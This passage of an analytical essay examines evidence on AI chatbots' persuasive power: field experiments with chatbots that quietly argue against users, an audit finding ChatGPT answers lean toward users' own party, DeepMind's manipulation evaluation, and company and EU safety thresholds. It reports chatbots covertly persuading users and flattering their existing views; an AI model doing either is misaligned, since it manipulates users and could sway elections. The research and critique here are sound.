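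If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the two effects are about 1 and 11 points. The larger effect is similar to those in the big survey experiments, so the overt conversation doesn't seem to have been unusually persuasive.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If half of the 3,160 participants talked to the opposing chatbot and half to a neutral one, and their initial and final opinions had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval around 0.034 would run from about −0.01 to 0.08. The top of that range is less than a quarter of 0.36.

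What the gap means depends on how often the topic arose. If the 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the opposing chatbot, it could have come about in very different ways:

| Share of users who discussed the issue | Average effect on those who did (SD) | Average effect on everyone (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 25% | 0.136 | 0.034 |
| 9.4% | 0.36 | 0.034 |

If everyone discussed the issue, quiet argument barely works in everyday use, and the researchers' inference is sound. If only 9.4% discussed it, quiet argument works as well as an overt conversation, and the only flaw in survey experiments is that they make everyone discuss the issue. In that second case, the risk would grow whenever people had a reason to ask about the issue. Residents of Nadia's city might rarely mention the driver charge in an ordinary month, but many would in the week before a referendum.

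Researchers can distinguish these cases without giving up random assignment. They can record when users raise the topic with either the neutral or the opposing chatbot, then compare the two groups, including only users who raised it at least once. The opposing chatbot doesn't argue about the issue until a user raises it, so its arguments can't affect who is included. Simply comparing users who raised the topic with users who didn't wouldn't work, because people who raise it probably care more about it.

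Secrecy probably doesn't explain the small effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence, so secrecy should, if anything, have helped the opposing chatbot. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference, and the data were about 6.5 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

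But a chatbot that has to hide its persuasion can't make many claims. In the comparison with expert human persuaders, the unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while a chatbot that slips an argument into an answer about parking might make only one or two. Participants could also easily see the purpose of the overt conversation, so some of the 21 points may reflect a wish to please the researchers.

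The experiment is better evidence about this kind of persuasion than about persuasion in general. It covered one policy issue, and persuasive effects vary a great deal between issues. To get large effects, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 policy positions from a pool of 688, mostly those on which people's views had moved furthest in an earlier study. A single issue could come from either end of such a ranking. Eight weeks may also be too short to show the full effect of repetition. If a weekly conversation adds 0.5 points and 95% of the effect remains each week, the total eventually approaches 10 points but is only 3.4 after eight weeks.

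A small average effect isn't necessarily harmless either. Suppose 200,000 people vote on the driver charge, half of them start out opposed, and they all use an assistant that quietly supports it. If it changes the minds of 1% of the opponents, 1,000 votes switch sides and the margin moves by 2,000, which could reverse a result of 50.4% to 49.6%. So the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. The effect of one overt conversation is a poor estimate of the effect of an assistant occasionally disagreeing with its users, and the risk also depends on how many people use the assistant and how close the vote is.

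### Reinforcement by a congenial chatbot

Both biases also worked against the opposing chatbot. Someone who prefers agreeable sources may change the subject when the chatbot disagrees, and someone who takes her own view for plain fact may decide that the chatbot is biased. Selective exposure and naive realism may therefore partly explain the small effect. The result doesn't show what effect a chatbot could have by agreeing with people for eight weeks.

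Ordinary chatbots seem to lean slightly towards their users. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers had 160 American ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions in the last days before the midterms. Each participant asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies then rated each answer's slant without knowing whether memory had been on.

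The difference between the two answers without memory shows how much ChatGPT's slant varies by chance. Answers with memory differed from those without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than this chance variation. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant was subtle, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. They found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, much as a chatbot might dwell on the studies in which shops lost trade.

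These results are preliminary, and they measure the chatbot's answers, not the users' opinions. The 0.10 is a fraction of the spread in how slanted answers are, so it is not comparable to the field experiment's 0.034, which is a fraction of the spread in what people believe.

There is little evidence on whether such a lean changes anyone's mind. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people discussed a topic with one of three kinds of chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot reinforced their view and 31% of those with a balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Counting changed opinions is also a poor way to detect reinforcement,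 because someone who becomes surer of the same opinion may not be counted as changing it.

To fill this gap, researchers could repeat the field experiment with a group whose chatbot quietly agrees with them. They would need to measure participants' certainty, willingness to act and opinion of the other side, as well as their position on the policy. This would be expensive, because an 80% chance of detecting another effect of 0.034 standard deviations would require about 4,900 people per group, even with the same strong correlation between initial and final opinions.

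### The missing real-world effects

Huge numbers of people already talk to chatbots. Some sceptics argue that if these systems were as persuasive in daily life as they are in experiments, we should have seen the consequences by now.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely researchers would have been to detect a large effect if there were one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots are having a large effect on public opinion. If researchers would have detected such an effect 90% of the time, their failure to find one should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they would have detected it 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

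Effects of this kind are hard to detect because conversations with chatbots are private, opinions move for many other reasons, and users may not notice the influence themselves. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 17.9% of people detected any bias when the chatbot was promoting certain books, and 9.5% did when it was told to conceal the promotion. The lack of an observed effect is therefore weak evidence against a shift of 1 point, or one that pushes two sides apart by equal amounts, but much stronger evidence against a 10-point shift by most of the population in one direction, which ordinary polls would pick up.

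Privacy can't explain a lack of evidence indefinitely, though. The ChatGPT audit examined answers in people's own accounts, although the researchers set the questions, and the field experiment measured opinions over eight weeks of chatbot use. Campaigns can also receive full transcripts of their chatbots' conversations with voters, according to CBS News. They could let independent researchers study these transcripts if voters agreed. If more such studies appear and still find no large effects, that would be stronger evidence that there are none.

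Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a different sceptical argument that doesn't rely on missing evidence. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots can change minds but calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting their view is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit such systems for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad.

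Simon's argument applies well to a campaign that has to find its own audience, as the response to those 3 million texts suggests, but less well to an assistant that people already use. Surveys cited by CITP Blog found that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how the question was asked. An assistant that leans towards what its users already think has little trouble keeping their attention, so selective exposure removes part of the bottleneck. The field experiment tested whether an assistant can shift users' views when it disagrees with them, but the question remains open for an assistant that agrees with them.

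### Thresholds at companies and in the European Union

These disputes matter in practice because developers and regulators use persuasion results to decide which models need extra safeguards. The main documents differ on whether persuasion is one of the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm would be a reasonably expected result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains the methods behind the results the company published with Gemini 3 Pro.

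That evaluation can't show directly whether a model has crossed the threshold, because causing severe harm in an experiment would be unethical. The researchers used milder outcomes, such as a donation to an invented charity, and reason that small harms to individuals could add up to large ones across a society. To get from these outcomes to severe harm, someone still has to estimate uptake, persistence and the other factors.

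The evaluation also reports its main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. On public policy, 46% of people switched sides after talking to the chatbot with only a hidden goal, compared with 31% after reading the cards. The odds ratio is (0.46 / 0.54) / (0.31 / 0.69), or about 1.9. The share who switched was about 1.5 times as large with the chatbot, but readers could take the odds ratio to mean it was nearly twice as large.

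OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. It said it would address persuasion risks through other means, including rules on how its models behave and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. A strong persuasion result therefore doesn't by itself trigger safeguards under the 2025 framework, though it could still lead the company to change a model or a usage policy.

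Developers of the most capable models can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The DeepMind researchers note that the Code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release also need to measure the process, because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before anyone has been harmed.

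None of these three 2025 documents calls for testing whether a model is more persuasive to people with a stronger bias. The eight manipulative cues in DeepMind's evaluation don't include selective exposure or naive realism. A developer could satisfy all three documents by reporting average effects and the frequency of manipulative cues, without calculating an exploitation contrast or letting anyone choose a chatbot. Companies and regulators revise these documents, so anyone who relies on them should check which version was in force when the test took place.

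### A checklist for judging claims about bias

A claim that a model exploits its audience's biases needs different evidence from a claim that it doesn't. These questions apply to both:

1. **Which bias does the claim concern?** "Confirmation bias" is too vague. The report should name the specific bias and explain how the researchers measured it, preferably before the conversation.
2. **Does the extra persuasion depend on the bias?** A large average effect isn't enough, and neither is a high rate of flattery. Look for the results of the fitted and neutral messages in both the strong-bias and weak-bias groups.
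3. **Were the facts the same?** Compare the number of claims and the length of the replies in each group. If the claim is about one-sided selection, look for a list of the evidence the chatbot left out.
4. **Could participants choose a source and leave?** A study that assigned everyone to a chatbot and dropped early leavers can't rule out selective exposure.
5. **Did the chatbot agree with some participants and disagree with others?** A chatbot that only opposes people can't show what reinforcement does.
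6. **Who decided that the chatbot was biased?** Participants' ratings can show naive realism only if independent raters found the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots equally one-sided.
7. **Were the participants people?** Simulated audiences and coded transcripts can show how a model behaves, but they need checking against human results before they support a claim about its influence.
8. **How large an effect could the study have missed?** For a claim that a model does not exploit a bias, the confidence interval matters more than the estimate.
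9. **What did people do, and when?** Check whether the study measured opinions or actions, and whether it measured them again weeks later.
10. **How often would this happen in ordinary use?** A claim about risk needs evidence of how many people would use the chatbot, how often the subject would come up and what else they would hear about it.
11. **Which model did the researchers test, and with what instructions?** A result for a model told to flatter people doesn't describe its default behaviour, and a result for one model may not apply to its successor.

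Suppose a developer announces, based on a paid survey, that its chatbot "does not exploit naive realism". In the survey, 2,000 people each had one conversation about the driver charge. The study measured the bias beforehand, kept the facts the same and found an exploitation contrast of 1 point, which was not statistically significant. With 500 people in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5, so the study can't rule out the 3-point contrast from the earlier example. The developer could accurately say that one flattering remark, in one conversation about one local issue, probably adds at most 4.5 points more among people with a strong bias than among people with a weak one.
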